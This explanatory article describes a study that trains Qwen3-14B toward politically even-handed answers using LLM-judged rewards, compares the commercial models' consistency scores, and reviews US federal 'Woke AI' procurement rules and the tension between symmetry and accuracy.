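Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. They took topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept those on which the American left and right disagree. Half of the prompts were questions about how good or bad a political figure, policy or movement is. The other half were requests that began "Tell me about" and named a topic. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

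For the first half of the prompts, the judge grades helpfulness from 0 to 5. These grades become rewards of -4, -2, -1, -0.5, 1 and 2, so only clearly helpful answers earn a positive reward.

For the second half, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. The judge places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The midpoint, 3, earns 4 points, while 2 and 4 earn 2 points, and 1 and 5 earn 1 point. The judge also grades the answer's usefulness, which is worth 0 points if the answer is broken, 1 if it sits on the fence and 3 if it is truly helpful. The reward is the product of the two numbers:

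| Slant | Broken answer | Fence-sitting answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the scores for balance and helpfulness makes it hard for an answer to earn much with only one of the two. A helpful answer with a slight slant earns more than a balanced answer that hedges. Adding the scores instead would have given a balanced but broken answer 4 points.

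The goal is for the model to treat paired subjects consistently, but neither reward compares two subjects. The model learns to be helpful on every topic and to write about each one from halfway between two slanted accounts. The test measures whether this training makes it treat different subjects alike.

### What changed

The table shows scores for the trained model and for commercial and open models available in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models.

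| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

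The trained model beat much larger models on both measures. Commercial models hadn't improved steadily. The average of the two scores fell from 64.7 percent for GPT-5 to 43.0 percent for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

Instructions alone did not have the same effect. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the written guidance on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, its answers became less one-sided but also less helpful. Its sentiment score rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

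The training also changed behavior that it hadn't targeted. In one test, the researchers made Qwen choose between outcomes for different numbers of people, then calculated how many people from one group it treated as worth a fixed number from another. Its valuations of people with different political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 after. For race, measured relative to white people, the factor fell from about 38 to about 3. The change was smaller for religions (2.6 to 2) and for public figures (35 to 15). An artificial choice about lives may not predict how a model treats people in conversation, but the result suggests that the training changed more than Qwen's word choice.

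Qwen's preference for Democratic policies shrank but did not disappear. The researchers had it choose between pairs of American policies and placed the results on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden scored -9.4 and Mitt Romney scored 9.5. Qwen moved from -8.1 to -5.0, which is still much closer to Biden than to Romney.

### How far to trust the scores

Language models wrote the reference answers, supplied the rewards and graded the test. To reduce the risk that Qwen had only learned what one model scores highly, Phan and colleagues used Gemini for training and GPT-5.5 for grading, then repeated the grading with three other judges. Trained Qwen had the best average with every judge, but its sentiment score ranged from 45.2 to 61.5 percent depending on the judge. All four judges could share a political lean that this check wouldn't reveal.

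The reference answers matter even more, because their midpoint defines balance. If the right-wing answer is too mild, that midpoint will be too far left. The researchers considered using GPT-5.5 to write the references, but the two answers were barely or not at all distinguishable in 55 percent of its pairs. Of Gemini's pairs, 98 percent were usable. That rating also came from a language model, and nobody had tested references written by people.

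Many of the pairings are open to dispute. The test pairs empathy with logic, Karl Marx with Adam Smith, and Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model that writes more harshly about Fuentes than about Piker might have a double standard, or it might be responding to what the two men have said. A higher helpfulness score is also not an improvement to someone who thinks an assistant should refuse to argue that a particular extremist is good.

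The results also depend heavily on how the request is worded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71 percent for sentiment consistency when told to "argue" a position but 18 percent when asked to "tell me how good" something was. Trained Qwen varied much less, from 52 to 67 percent. All the requests were about American or Western politics, and each was a single message, so the test can't detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

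### What developers and the US government require

Anthropic's public evaluation also uses pairs of requests from opposing sides. A model passes if it treats the two comparably, whether it helps with both or refuses both. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. It also counts how often the model volunteers opposing perspectives. When Phan and colleagues ran this evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91 percent and Grok 4.3 53 percent. Training raised Qwen from 82 to 98 percent.

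Claude can score 90 percent here and 39 percent for sentiment consistency because the first score measures whether it helps both sides to a similar extent, and the second measures whether it uses similar rhetoric about them. A company could give very different impressions depending on which of the two scores it published.

OpenAI's evaluation grades each answer on its own for five kinds of bias. This works for topics with no obvious counterpart, but it can miss a double standard that is visible only when two acceptable answers are compared. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, includes goals for neutrality under the heading "Seek the truth together".

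The US federal government now makes neutrality a condition of selling language models to its agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the order targets models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

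Vought's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office in December, told agencies how to carry out the order. The memo is much less heated than the order. The word "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's title, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

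The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide a usage policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, but should avoid demanding a model's parameters. The agency can end the contract if a seller refuses to fix a violation. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages compliance. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

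The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put these rules into practice on May 8, 2026. The department's contracting officers must add a clause on the two principles to new contracts for language models, and contractors must pass it to their subcontractors. The department also calls for independent testing with paired prompts and for checks on whether a model's behavior drifts over time. For now, it exempts contracts to manage and operate its facilities because it has not decided how the rules should apply to research.

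It is unclear how these rules apply to a lean that a model inherited from its training text. The order requires the model to be neutral, but it only prohibits developers from adding partisan judgments intentionally. A developer who left an inherited lean in place would not have added it intentionally, yet the model might still fail a test with paired prompts. Vought also doesn't explain which principle takes priority if an accurate answer favors one party.

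### Equal treatment and accuracy

Symmetry is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide which party is right. A developer who wants an assistant to be accurate about immigration must judge a lot of disputed evidence, and the developer's own politics may influence those judgments. It is easier to check whether the assistant demands equally strong evidence from both sides. Partisans also tend to believe that their opponents' claims deserve extra scrutiny, so if developers allow unequal treatment whenever they think the claims are unequal, they give every partisan an excuse for a double standard.

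But claims are often unequal, and treating them equally can mislead people. If one politician has been convicted of fraud and another has a clean record, an assistant that describes their honesty in the same tone unfairly favors the first. Phan and colleagues list this problem among manipulative techniques and call it "false balance". Yet their reward for balance is highest midway between a left-wing and a right-wing account, and it has no separate term for accuracy.

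They reply that the training targets only positions on which the left and right disagree. This works if both reference answers get the facts right and differ only in emphasis, but if one distorts the facts, the midpoint contains part of the distortion. They also accept that the midpoint may not be what most people would agree on, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who deliberate about policy.

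Training a model to be accurate may also make it less politically symmetric. When Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on popular datasets of true and false statements, the models tended to develop a left-leaning bias. One explanation is that the left's views more often match the facts in those datasets. But whoever chose the facts may have picked more that are awkward for the right, or the models may have learned to prefer a style of writing that is more common on the left. Researchers could test these explanations by training on equal numbers of facts that are awkward for each side.

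Much of the dispute disappears if we ask models to apply the same standards to both parties rather than give the same answers about them. If the evidence against an accused Republican is stronger than the evidence against an accused Democrat, a fair judge should be more confident in the allegation against the Republican. This judge would wrongly count as biased on a test that required equal confidence in both allegations. Changing only the politicians' parties, while keeping the evidence the same, avoids that mistake.
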